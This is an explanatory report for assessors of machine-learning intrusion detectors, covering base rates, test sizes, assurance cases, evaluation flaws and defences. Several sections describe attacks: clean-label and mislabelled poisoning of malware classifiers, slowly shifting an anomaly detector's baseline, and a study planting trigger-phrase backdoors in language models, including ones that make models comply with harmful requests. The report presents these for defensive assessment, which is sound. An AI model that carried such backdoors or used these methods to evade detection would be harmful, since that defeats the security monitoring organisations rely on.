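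It is also a reason to distrust precision figures from benchmarks. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports 97.6 per cent precision and a 0.9 per cent false-positive rate for a simple detector on one public dataset. By the formula above, both figures can be true only if at least 27 per cent of the test items were malicious. At the gateway's base rate, the same detector would raise about 90,000 false alerts a day and have a precision of about 0.1 per cent. The paper recommends comparing detectors at false-positive rates that analysts could cope with.

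### How much testing the limits need

Suppose the assessor runs *n* benign events through the detector and sees no false alerts. If the true false-positive rate is *p* and the events are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To support a limit of 0.001 per cent, the assessor needs about 300,000 independent benign events with no false alerts.

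One false alert raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the assessor would then need about 474,000 events. Even a detector whose true false-positive rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300,000 events without a false alert. A supplier should therefore want a longer test that allows a few false alerts, and the assessor should fix the length and the number allowed before anyone sees the results.

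A small test with zero errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) reports a laboratory trial of 538 events, of which 105 were attacks. The random forest raised no false alarms on the other 433. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still have been as high as 0.7 per cent, or about 70,000 false alerts a day at the gateway. It caught only one of the attacks. Suricata, a tool that matches traffic against signatures, caught 61 but raised 97 false alarms. The random forest was trained on a public benchmark, and the experimenters suggest that differences between the benchmark and the laboratory traffic may explain its poor result.

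Detection rates need a separate calculation, since attacks are much harder to collect than benign events. If a detector catches 99 of 100 test attacks, the exact 95 per cent interval for its true detection rate runs from roughly 94.6 per cent to nearly 100. If the true rate were at the lower end, the detector would catch 99 or more of the 100 attacks only 2.5 per cent of the time. This result supports the claim of at least 90 per cent, but to support a claim of 99 per cent the assessor would need 299 attacks without a miss.

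Both calculations assume that events are independent, but real traffic is correlated. At 10 million events a day, 300,000 pass through the gateway in about 43 minutes. A sample taken during one quiet lunchtime would contain thousands of near-identical connections to the same few services. If the detector handles one of them correctly, it will probably handle the rest correctly too, so the repeats add little evidence.

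Survey statisticians estimate how many independent events a grouped sample is worth by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of events in each group and *ρ* measures how alike events in a group are, from 0 to 1. If the 300,000 connections came from 3,000 machines, with 100 from each and a *ρ* of 0.1, they would be worth only about 27,500 independent ones. The bound would rise to about 0.011 per cent, or roughly 1,100 false alerts a day. This is an approximation, and the assessor cannot estimate *ρ* from the errors if the test produced none. It is safer to spread the sample over many days, departments and services.

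The same problem affects the attacks. If the 100 samples are ten versions each of ten malware tools, and versions of the same tool nearly always get the same label, the test is closer to ten independent trials than to 100. Even if the detector catches all ten tools, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its detection rate is at least 74 per cent, well short of the claim.

The interval describes only attacks from the same source as the test set, so it would not cover an attacker who adapts, even if the sample were perfectly independent. Hoffman describes a hypothetical malware classifier that spots 99 per cent of samples but fails completely against a clever deception. This is why the claim includes a separate 70 per cent limit, which needs testing by people who actively try to evade the detector.

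### A small assurance case

The assessor now has several kinds of evidence and a list of conditions that each depends on. An *assurance case* sets these out as a structured argument, so that a reader can see which evidence supports which part of the claim and what could undermine it. For the gateway, a short version might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
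| The detector flags no more than 0.001% of benign connections | No false alerts on 300,000 benign connections, sampled over 60 working days and every department | The sampled connections are nearly independent, and traffic from January to March will resemble them |
| It flags at least 90% of malware connections | It caught 99 of 100 unrelated malware tools that its developers had never seen | Attackers will use broadly similar tools |
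| It flags at least 70% after an attacker adapts | Testers spent ten days trying to disguise malware traffic | A real attacker has no more time, knowledge or access than the testers |
| An analyst examines every alert | Staff cleared 200 alerts a day in a two-week trial | Staffing and the number of attacks stay about the same |
| Live data match the test data | Engineers compared records from the live sensor with the test records | Nobody changes the sensor or parser without a new comparison |

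All five parts have to hold. Suppose one department adopts a new video service, and the detector mistakes its regular connections for malware. The assumption about ordinary traffic would fail even though the model had not changed. Because the table lists that assumption, the agency can assign someone to watch for new services and can suspend the certificate if false alerts exceed the limit.

Measuring missed attacks takes more work than measuring false alerts. To count false alerts, analysts need to investigate only the connections that the detector flags. Missed attacks generate no alert, so testers have to plant known attacks and count how many the detector misses.

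An assurance case can also make a weak argument look thorough. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case, the equivalent document for an aircraft, had largely assumed that the aircraft was already safe. The agency can reduce this risk by paying someone other than the supplier to look for evidence against each row.

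### Is machine learning suited to the task?

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that finding intrusions is much harder for machine learning than the tasks at which it had succeeded, and that this helped explain why few operators used machine-learning detectors despite years of research.

Their main target was anomaly detection. Machine learning is good at finding things that resemble earlier examples, such as books bought by customers with similar tastes, but an anomaly detector has to find attacks that resemble nothing in its training data. This works only under a closed-world assumption, that the training data covers all normal activity, and real networks are too varied for that.

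Errors are also more serious in security. A bad book recommendation does a shop little harm, but a false alert wastes an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be disastrous. Even a correct alert may not help much if it only reports that a connection is unusual, because the analyst still has to work out what happened. Sommer and Paxson called this the *semantic gap*. *Mind the Gap* (2020) identifies six challenges in their argument, including the difficulty of sound evaluation and the presence of an adversary.

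They recommended a narrow task, a clear threat model and an effort to understand why a detector gets its results, rather than abandoning machine learning. The gateway claim follows much of this advice. Its detector also learns from labelled malware, so the objection about finding things unlike earlier examples applies mainly to new kinds of attack. The semantic gap and the consequences of errors remain problems.

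Later researchers have mostly accepted the diagnosis. When the paper won an award in 2020, Sommer said that the challenges for anomaly detection "remain largely the same today", according to Corelight (2020), the network-monitoring company he and Paxson helped to found. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found common errors in how security researchers test their models and repeated the call to leave the closed world. Four years later, Husák and colleagues thought the situation seemed unchanged. Most of the projects they found on GitHub could process only stored datasets, not live traffic.

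They found one promising exception. Slips, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, combines several models with lists of known threats and hand-written rules, and raises an alert only after enough evidence has accumulated. This could reduce false alerts, since a single odd connection would not trigger one, but the delay might give an intruder more time.

Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023), in *SoK*, are more hopeful. They attribute much of practitioners' scepticism to research that tries to beat earlier scores and ignores deployment conditions. They retested existing methods under hundreds of configurations, with different attackers and on four hardware platforms, and surveyed security practitioners about their approach. If they are right, better evaluation could show where machine learning is worth using. But they also concluded that published research gives little basis for estimating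 the value of machine learning in detecting intrusions.

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) presents the closed-world and base-rate problems as reasons to adopt a newer kind of detector, which looks up relevant information and reasons about it. Such a detector might narrow the semantic gap by explaining each alert to analysts. It would still face the same base rate, so its false-positive rate would have to be just as low, and knowledge poisoning and prompt injection would give intruders new ways to deceive it.

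Results from live networks would best settle the disagreement, but few are public. Husák and colleagues suggest treating most of the models as roughly equivalent until researchers measure detectors on live networks, or at least across several datasets. An assessor who agrees would give little weight to a supplier's lead of 0.1 percentage points on a benchmark and would ask for a trial at the agency's own gateway.

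## Vetting training data, labels and updates against poisoning

The gateway claim assumes that an attacker can change only his own traffic, so poisoning needs a separate check. That check has to begin long before a trial at the gateway, because the trial would look normal if the poisoning affected only files that the attacker had not yet sent.

### Where an attacker can reach a training sample

Suppose a stranger uploads a small file-conversion program to a public malware repository that the gateway's supplier uses to train the part of the detector that scans files. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a common route into commercial products. A good classifier may need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files, and harmless software is so varied that few companies could collect enough of it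 alone. Suppliers therefore take files from shared feeds, where attackers can also submit them, and there are so many files that inspecting them is very hard.

The platform then labels the program by running it through a pool of antivirus engines from other vendors and recording their verdicts. The attacker can't set those verdicts, but he can predict some of them. He can submit a harmless program that contains a pattern he wants the model to associate with safe software, and the engines will correctly classify it as harmless. Researchers call this *clean-label* poisoning. He could instead submit new malware that the engines don't recognise yet, which would be mislabelled as safe. Several engines may also make the same mistake if their makers copy verdicts from one another, so five matching verdicts can be little more reliable than one.

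Other samples arrive as customer telemetry, the records that an installed product sends back to its supplier. An attacker can send such records by buying the product and running it on his own machines, or by using a machine he has already infected. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert as harmless, the supplier can also receive that mistake as a training label.

The supplier may also build on someone else's published model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could download a popular model, train a hidden behaviour into it and upload it again under a similar name. A supplier could vet every file in its own collection and still inherit that behaviour. The paper cites early work in which a backdoor in an image classifier survived when the model was adapted to a new task.

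Finally, each time the supplier retrains the detector, perhaps every week, an attacker can try all of these routes again. The assessor's approval of the original training set does not cover data added since.

### How an intruder can become part of normal traffic

An anomaly detector that keeps updating its baseline of normal activity has no labels to corrupt, but an intruder can shift that baseline just by being active. Suppose such a detector tracks how much data an office computer sends out each day. It keeps a running average, *m*, and raises an alert if the day's total, *x*, is more than 1.5*m*. Each night it replaces *m* with 0.9*m* + 0.1*x*.

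If the average is 100 megabytes, an intruder who steals 1,000 megabytes in a day will trigger an alert. But if he keeps each day's total just below the limit of 1.5 times the average, the average rises by about 5 per cent a day, because 0.9*m* + 0.1 × 1.5*m* = 1.05*m*. After 40 days the average is about 700 megabytes and the limit about 1,050, so he can take the 1,000 megabytes without an alert. Leaving flagged days out of the average would not help, because the detector never flags any.

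The agency could also compare each computer's average with a fixed record from a trusted period, and ask an analyst to look whenever the average has doubled. In this example, that would happen on day 15. It would also happen when a department started sending video, so analysts would spend some of their time checking harmless changes. The record would have to come from before the intruder got in.

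According to Severi and colleagues, Kloft and Laskov derived theoretical bounds on poisoning a detector that measures distance from a continually updated centre. Cretu and colleagues trained many small models on separate portions of the data and used their votes to decide what to remove. Rubinstein and colleagues used robust statistics, which reduce the influence of a small number of unusual values. Voting and robust statistics work best when the poison is a small part of the data, so they are less suited to a patient intruder who alters every day's total.

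An intruder who made his changes gradually would also look innocent under a rule of thumb in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance says that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This may well be true of most changes, since networks change slowly all the time for ordinary reasons. But an agency that treated every gradual change as drift, and retrained its detector to fit, would be helping the intruder.

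### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues tested clean-label poisoning on EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program with 2,351 numerical features. The training set had 600,000 files, half of them malicious. They added a pattern, called a *trigger*, to some of the harmless files and left the labels correct. They chose the trigger with software that estimates how far each feature pushes a model towards a verdict.

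They then added the same trigger to malware that an unpoisoned model had detected every time. The poisoned model, built from decision trees, detected less than 3 per cent of it. The attack had altered 6,000 files, or 1 per cent of the training set, and the trigger used eight features. The model's accuracy on files without the trigger fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

The attack also worked on other models and file types, though less well on some:

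| Files and model | Share of training data poisoned | Malware with the trigger that the model still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Windows programs, decision trees | 1% | Under 3% |
| Windows programs, neural network (32-feature trigger) | 1% | About 5% |
| PDF files, random forest | 1.5% | About 21% |
| Android apps, linear model | 2% | About 43% |

The two Windows results are a worst case, because the attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files. In real programs, many such changes would break the file or contradict one another. When Severi and colleagues limited the attacker to the 17 features their tool could reliably change, the decision-tree model still detected 56 to 83 per cent of the malware with the trigger, depending on how the attacker chose the trigger. The changes also stopped some of the malware from working, and 61 to 66 per cent of the successfully altered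 samples kept their malicious function in sandbox tests.

The attacker needs to know which features the model uses, but he doesn't need the model. In one test he designed the trigger on his own neural network and used it against the decision trees. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, detection of malware carrying the trigger fell by about 82 per cent. A much weaker attacker, who had a substitute model, a fifth of the training data and only the 17 features, reduced detection by about 11 per cent, and had to poison 4 per cent of the data to reduce it by about 40 per cent.

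These experiments are several years old, so an assessor can learn little about a current product from the exact percentages. Poisoning through shared feeds is still plausible, and a supplier should be able to explain what now prevents it.

### What wrong labels do to a detector that keeps learning

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, studied the other case, in which malware enters the training data with a harmless label. They used 12,500 Windows files, half of them malicious. The defender trained on 40 per cent of the files, and the rest were split equally among an incoming feed, a filter for that feed and a final test. The attacker, who couldn't see the defender's model, trained a separate one on public data, then disguised malware by adding pieces of harmless programs to it.

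One of the smallest disguises, which added two entries to the list of outside functions that a program uses, did the most damage. When files disguised this way made up 2.85 per cent of the training data, the detection rate fell from 94.7 to 86.0 per cent. Heavier disguises did less harm, leaving the rate at about 93 per cent even when they made up more than 5 per cent of the data. The damage came from the wrong labels, since performance stayed stable when Dolejš and colleagues labelled the disguised files correctly.

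The attack barely changed one common measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), which fell from 0.9922 to 0.9918. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The alert threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and the false-positive rate fell from 3.2 to 0.9 per cent. The poisoned model could still rank files almost as well as before, but much of the malware now scored below the higher threshold.

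A likely explanation is that the defender chose the threshold to keep false alarms rare. Malware labelled as harmless gets high scores and counts as false alarms, so the defender raises the threshold to avoid them. If this is right, the supplier could recover much of the loss by setting the threshold using a small set of trusted files. Dolejš and colleagues did not test this. They call their evaluation preliminary, and it covers a single round of poisoning, while a real attacker could poison the data again at every retraining.

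### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

NSA recommends adding more clean data as one defence against poisoning, provided the poisoned examples are few, with the aim that the model "forgets" them.

Evidence from language models casts doubt on this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the larger ones trained on more text, as is usual. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by random text into each training set. They then tested whether the finished model would produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

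The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The result was similar when Souly and colleagues gave existing models further training to refuse harmful requests, and planted a trigger that made them comply. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

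In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor gradually weakened. NSA's advice may therefore work better when the clean data comes after the poison than when the two are mixed. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training that developers give a model before release.

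The figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to a malware classifier, which is a different kind of model doing a different task. It is more relevant to newer detectors built on language models. For any detector, though, the result is a reason to ask the supplier how many samples one outsider could contribute. An answer given only as a percentage could make a large number sound negligible, since 1 per cent of the data in the EMBER experiments was 6,000 files.

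### The controls, from collection to rollback

An agency can require several controls on the data and on each new version of the model. None stops every attack described above, and some stop only one.

The first is a provenance record, which shows where each sample came from and how it has been handled since. NSA recommends a signed ledger that allows entries to be added but not removed. For the file-conversion program, it would record the repository, the account that uploaded it, the date and the engines that voted on its label. If that account was later found to belong to an attacker, the supplier could find everything it had submitted and every model trained on it. This search would be impossible without such records, so GAO's finding about undocumented data at DHS matters here. But the record would not have shown that the program was suspicious, and an attacker can open a new account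 for each upload.

Hashes and digital signatures protect samples from later changes. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its contents. NSA puts the cost of an effective attack on one such dataset as low as 60 dollars. If the list includes a hash of each original item, the replacement won't match it. A signature also shows who approved the item. NSA advises people to sign every revision they make, and to stop a training run if the database's certificate fails verification.

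However, a signature proves only where a program came from. It would still be valid if the program contained a trigger when the supplier signed it. NSA similarly notes that content credentials, which are signed histories for media files, cannot show by themselves whether the content is true. It also suggests that buyers require certificates stating that data and models are free from "known compromised data", but a supplier could honestly sign one without ever having looked for such data.

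Label checks address the weakness that Dolejš and colleagues exploited. Analysts can examine a random sample from each source, or the supplier can wait a few weeks for the antivirus engines to catch up with new malware and then run them again. If 2.85 per cent of files were mislabelled, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 94 per cent of the time. If only 250 files in 10 million were mislabelled, a sample of 1,000 would have a 2.5 per cent chance of including one. Label checks would miss clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct.

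Dolejš and colleagues also tried an automatic filter that used three models trained on separate data. One examined each incoming file's bytes, another its text and libraries, and the third its structure. The pipeline accepted a file only if all three agreed. This stopped 95.6 per cent of the most heavily disguised files, but the structural model alone stopped 94.2 per cent, while the other two stopped 25 and 18 per cent. These heavily disguised files did relatively little damage, though Dolejš and colleagues describe the more harmful small changes as highly detectable too. The filter kept only 84.5 per cent of the clean data, and if the rejected files were mostly unusual ones, the detector could become worse at recognising unusual but harmless software.

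Outlier screening flags samples that differ from the rest, whatever their labels. Severi and colleagues tested it with an isolation forest, an algorithm that finds data points that are easy to separate from others. When the trigger used rare or weakly informative values, the screening removed all 6,000 poisoned files, but also about 11,000 clean ones. They then tried a stealthier trigger made from values that often occur together in harmless software. When they used it against the decision-tree model, the same screening removed only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files and nearly 9,000 clean ones.

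Screening can still force an attacker to accept a weaker backdoor. With the 17-feature limit, the stealthy trigger let only about 17 per cent of the malware past the decision trees, while the more conspicuous ones let through more than 40 per cent. But screening needs careful preparation, because the isolation forest worked only on the 32 most important features. When Severi and colleagues gave it all the features, it found about 1 per cent of the poison.

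NSA calls for verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, but it doesn't describe how to release a new version in stages. The agency can borrow staged release from ordinary software practice. The supplier would hold new samples back for a few weeks, train a candidate on them, and run it alongside the current detector without letting it raise alerts. If the candidate did not flag 40 files that the current version flagged, analysts could examine those files before anyone relied on it. They should also compare the candidate with a much older version, since slow poisoning may change the detector very little from one week to the next. Neither comparison would reveal a backdoor until a file with the trigger arrived.

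A trusted holdout set makes the comparison more reliable. The agency collects and labels the files in this set itself, keeps them away from the supplier and tests every new version of the detector on them. If the set had contained 1,000 malicious files, the poisoning in the Dolejš experiment would have increased the number the detector missed from 53 to about 140. A test set drawn from the same poisoned feed could have hidden the loss, because its wrong labels would count some missed malware as correct answers. Testing on even a well-protected holdout set won't reveal a backdoor if none of the files contains the trigger. The set also becomes outdated, and each file added to update it gives an attacker another chance to poison it.

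If these checks fail, the agency needs to be able to return to an earlier version, so it has to keep the old model, its threshold, its parsers and a record of its training data, and practise the switch before an emergency. In the Dolejš experiment, restoring the model but not the old threshold could have left much of the damage in place. Choosing a version from before the poisoning began is harder. If the attack started six months ago, the last clean model will not have been trained on malware that has appeared since. With good provenance records, the supplier could instead remove the suspect samples and retrain. Some training methods also put a mathematical limit on the effect a given number of poisoned samples can have.

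### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

An agency that buys a finished model may never see the training data, so it can't apply most of these controls itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up its TrojAI programme to find out whether a scanner could detect a backdoor from the model alone. The programme announced its plans in 2019 and published its final report in January 2026. Evaluators trained clean and backdoored models and released some for research teams to practise on. NIST then ran the teams' scanners on others the teams had not seen.

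Reese and colleagues describe two main methods for detecting backdoors in a model. *Weight analysis* looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal numbers. A team calculates statistics from many models known to be clean or backdoored, then trains another model to tell the two kinds apart. *Trigger inversion* searches for a small change to the input that consistently pushes the model towards one answer. Such a change may be the attacker's trigger. Weight analysis is fast but less effective on large models, while trigger inversion needs more computing time and can fail if the trigger is complex.

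Results varied widely across security models. The best scanners had an AUC of 0.99 on small neural networks that classified PDF files or Android apps, but two teams' scanners scored only 0.71 and 0.72 on models that separated botnet traffic from ordinary applications. The botnet models are more like the gateway's connection detector. They read the first 784 bytes of a network session as a small image, and the triggers were in the packet's payload.

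Suppose that the scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. If the agency is willing to reject 10 per cent of clean models, a scanner with an AUC of 0.71 will catch about 31 per cent of backdoored ones, and a scanner with an AUC of 0.99 will catch about 98 per cent. The base rate is a problem here too. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, about ten out of eleven warnings from the better scanner will be false.

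The scores may also overstate how well the scanners would work in practice. Teams could practise on models made in the same way as the test models, and Reese and colleagues found that many scanners were very sensitive to changes in training settings, such as the learning rate. An agency examining a single unfamiliar product would have no similar models to practise on. In one test on language models, four scanners had perfect scores when the triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied, and the worst was close to guesswork. Weaker triggers made little difference in an earlier test on question-answering models. A less reliable trigger may still be enough for an attacker who can send the same malware many times.

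If the supplier adapted a public model, the agency should ask for the exact original, because Reese and colleagues found that backdoors are much easier to find when the two models are compared. The agency can also check the model's structure against the published design, since some backdoors are in the structure rather than the weights.

If a scanner finds a backdoor, repairing the model may not fully remove it. The teams tried several removal methods and often weakened backdoors, but they could not guarantee that a repaired model was clean. An agency that has an older version it trusts would usually do better to restore that version.

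The warning may not mean that anyone attacked the model. Some clean models set off the scanners because they had learned accidental shortcuts from their training data. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". The malware model that treated one company's name as a sign of safety had learned one. Scanners can't reliably distinguish these shortcuts from planted triggers.

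## Finding faulty logic in a detector that scores well

A high test score can hide a shortcut, like the malware model's trust in one company's name, or other faults. Suppose the gateway's supplier reports a 99 per cent detection rate, but in its first month the detector catches only half of the attacks that the agency's testers plant. The assessor needs to know which of three faults is responsible, because each has a different remedy.

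The supplier may have run a flawed test, for example on near-copies of the training data. In that case, the 99 per cent score was wrong from the start, and the detector has not become worse since. Repeating the test with properly separated data reveals this fault if the score falls.

A detector that scores well may have learned a shortcut, a pattern that happens to separate malicious from benign events in one collection of data. Keeping the training and test data separate will not expose the shortcut if both contain the pattern. The score falls only when someone removes the pattern or tests the model on data from elsewhere.

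Or the code around the model may contain an error. If the gateway's software passes features *a* and *k* in the wrong order, the infected laptop's sum falls from 1.7 to −2.8 and its score from 0.85 to 0.06. The supplier's laboratory, which runs its own correct code, still gets 0.85 for the same event, and this mismatch is the sign of the fault.

### Tests that flatter the detector

Arp and colleagues, in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the mistakes, and the papers discussed the mistakes they contained in only 22 per cent of cases. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent what the detector will face, was at least partly present in 90 per cent of papers. Data snooping,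 where training uses information that would not be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73 per cent.

The reviewers also wrote to the researchers behind the 30 papers. Replies came from 49 people who had worked on 13 of the papers, and all agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the mistakes. The sample consists of prominent research, so it can't be used to estimate how often commercial suppliers make the same mistakes. But if careful academics make them under peer review, an assessor should not assume that a supplier's marketing figures are free of them.

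One experiment shows how sampling bias can produce a shortcut. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps, taken either from Chinese app stores or from Google Play. A model using the features of DREBIN, a well-known research detector, found 96 per cent of the malicious apps when they came from the Chinese stores and 85 per cent when they came from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 per cent, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones by ten to one. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless, so the model had partly learned which store an app came from.

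Another experiment tested whether a complicated detector was doing anything that a crude rule could not. Kitsune is an intrusion detector that feeds 115 features into a group of neural networks. The rule counted the packets in each ten-second window and flagged unusually high or low counts. On a recording of the Mirai malware spreading through a small network, with one false alarm per thousand harmless packets, the rule detected 99.6 per cent of malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2 per cent. The attack was easy to detect in this recording because all harmless traffic seemed to stop when it began. The result does not show that counting packets would find Mirai on a real network, where the attack would be a tiny part of the traffic. But a supplier who reports a score on such a recording should also report what a crude rule scores on it.

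### Training on the future

A common way to test a classifier is *cross-validation*. The developer shuffles the data, divides it into perhaps ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. If the data cover three years, the model will learn from 2016 malware before it is tested on 2014 malware, an advantage it will never have at the gateway.

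Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malicious. They tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, and got these F1 scores:

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation over all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
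| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so shuffling usually puts at least one member of each family in the training set, and the model recognises its relatives in the test set. When the harmless and malicious apps come from different periods, the model can also learn to tell old apps from new ones. For example, if all the malware dated from before 2016, a programming function that Google introduced that year would look like a sign of safety.

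The proportion of malware in the test also affects the score. With 90 per cent malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.96 even when the dates were in the right order. A program that called every app malicious would score about 0.95, because its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.9. DREBIN scored 0.94, slightly worse than that program.

Even the realistic figures may slightly overstate performance. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus engines had flagged, about 13 per cent of the source collection, because their true labels were uncertain. Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain cases from test data, since a working detector would have to deal with them.

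The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. For the gateway, the assessor should ask for the date of the latest event that influenced the model, its features or its threshold, and accept only results on later events. The supplier should report those results month by month, because a yearly average could hide a steep fall in the last quarter.

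### Errors in the CIC-IDS-2017 traffic data

Sometimes the test data are wrong. CIC-IDS-2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is one of the most widely used collections for testing network detectors. It covers 40 hours of traffic over five days, including staged attacks. A program called CICFlowMeter turned the raw packets into *flows*, records that each summarise one exchange between two machines using about 80 features.

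Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found faults in how the makers of CICIDS2017 generated attacks, constructed flows, calculated features and assigned labels. They reconstructed or relabelled more than 20 per cent of the traces. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, reported further, previously undocumented errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. Practitioners often treat labels as the truth and rarely check them, according to *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*.

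Such errors can also lower a model's score, because a model that correctly identifies an attack gets no credit if the flow is labelled "benign". *Network Intrusion Detection* reports that when researchers extracted the flows again with a new program, every algorithm they tried scored higher than on the original data. A low score on the original data is therefore also poor evidence of a detector's quality. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists repaired versions by different teams, so two suppliers' scores are comparable only if both used the same version.

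*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts from a corrected release but still removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. If copies of a flow land in both the training and test sets, a model can classify the test copy correctly just by memorising it. About 1.7 million flows remain, but only 104 are web attacks and 11 are attacks using Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's memory. The study leaves Heartbleed out and tests on 32 web attacks. A detector that caught all 32 could still have a true detection rate of 91 per cent, even if the attacks were independent.

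### Errors in the code around the model

Many of these faults came from bugs in CICFlowMeter. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) lists duplicated features, miscalculated features and wrongly identified protocols among the criticisms of the tool. CICFlowMeter also did not always detect the end of a connection correctly. If a program closes a record too early, the last few packets can become a separate flow, and a model could learn to treat these fragments as a kind of traffic. *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) describes a replacement, LycoSTand, which corrects this problem. It also avoids the calculation errors by setting every feature to zero at the start of a flow and updating it with each packet.

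The patched program still behaves differently from the equipment on real networks. Standard flow meters close the record of a long connection at regular intervals, even while data are still moving. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that neither the original nor the patched CICFlowMeter does this. For example, an intruder might steal 400 megabytes at a steady rate over two hours. A model trained on CICFlowMeter's output might learn from a single 400-megabyte record of that theft. If the gateway's sensor closes records every 30 minutes, the same theft produces four 100-megabyte records, none of which looks like the training example.

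An accuracy test in the supplier's laboratory will miss differences between the features computed in training and those computed by the live system, because the laboratory uses the same program for training and testing. The assessor should capture raw packets at the gateway, run them through both the supplier's training code and the live system, and compare the features field by field. For a few events, an engineer should also work out the features by hand, in case both programs share a bug. The comparison should include the number and order of the fields, since a mismatch in the number of fields led to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

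Preprocessing can also remove information that the model needs. VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for *buffer overflows*, where a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. Its preprocessing cuts each piece of source code to 50 symbols and replaces numbers with generic labels. The network scored an AUC of 0.984, even though Arp and colleagues found that these steps can make it impossible to tell how big the block is or whether the data fit.

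Researchers concluded that VulDeePecker, a detector of vulnerable code, was relying on accidental patterns in the data, such as memory sizes that appeared almost exclusively in safe code. At the same false-positive rate, a linear model 18 times smaller that looked only at short runs of symbols caught 96 per cent of the vulnerable code, while VulDeePecker caught 82 per cent. This suggests that evaluators can do a simple check on any detector by giving an expert exactly the input that the model receives. If the expert could not possibly decide from that input and the model is nearly always right, the model may well be using a shortcut.

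### Turning an opaque model into a readable tree

The weights of the three-feature gateway model show what it relies on. Most working detectors are *black boxes*, which means that a person can see the inputs and outputs but can't follow the steps between them. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced a tool called Trustee that approximates a black box with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about features. It works like this:

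1. The black box labels all of its own training data. These answers replace the true labels, because the tree has to copy the model, including its mistakes.
2. Trustee draws a random sample, perhaps 30 per cent of the data, and trains a tree on part of it.
3. It compares the tree with the black box on the rest of the sample. Wherever they disagree, it adds the item to the pool again with the black box's answer, so that later trees get more practice on difficult cases.
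4. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest *fidelity*, which is an F1 score that treats the black box's answers as correct.
5. It prunes the tree to the branches that handle the most items. Ten branches is a reasonable start.
6. It repeats the whole process about ten times and selects the tree that agrees most often with the others.

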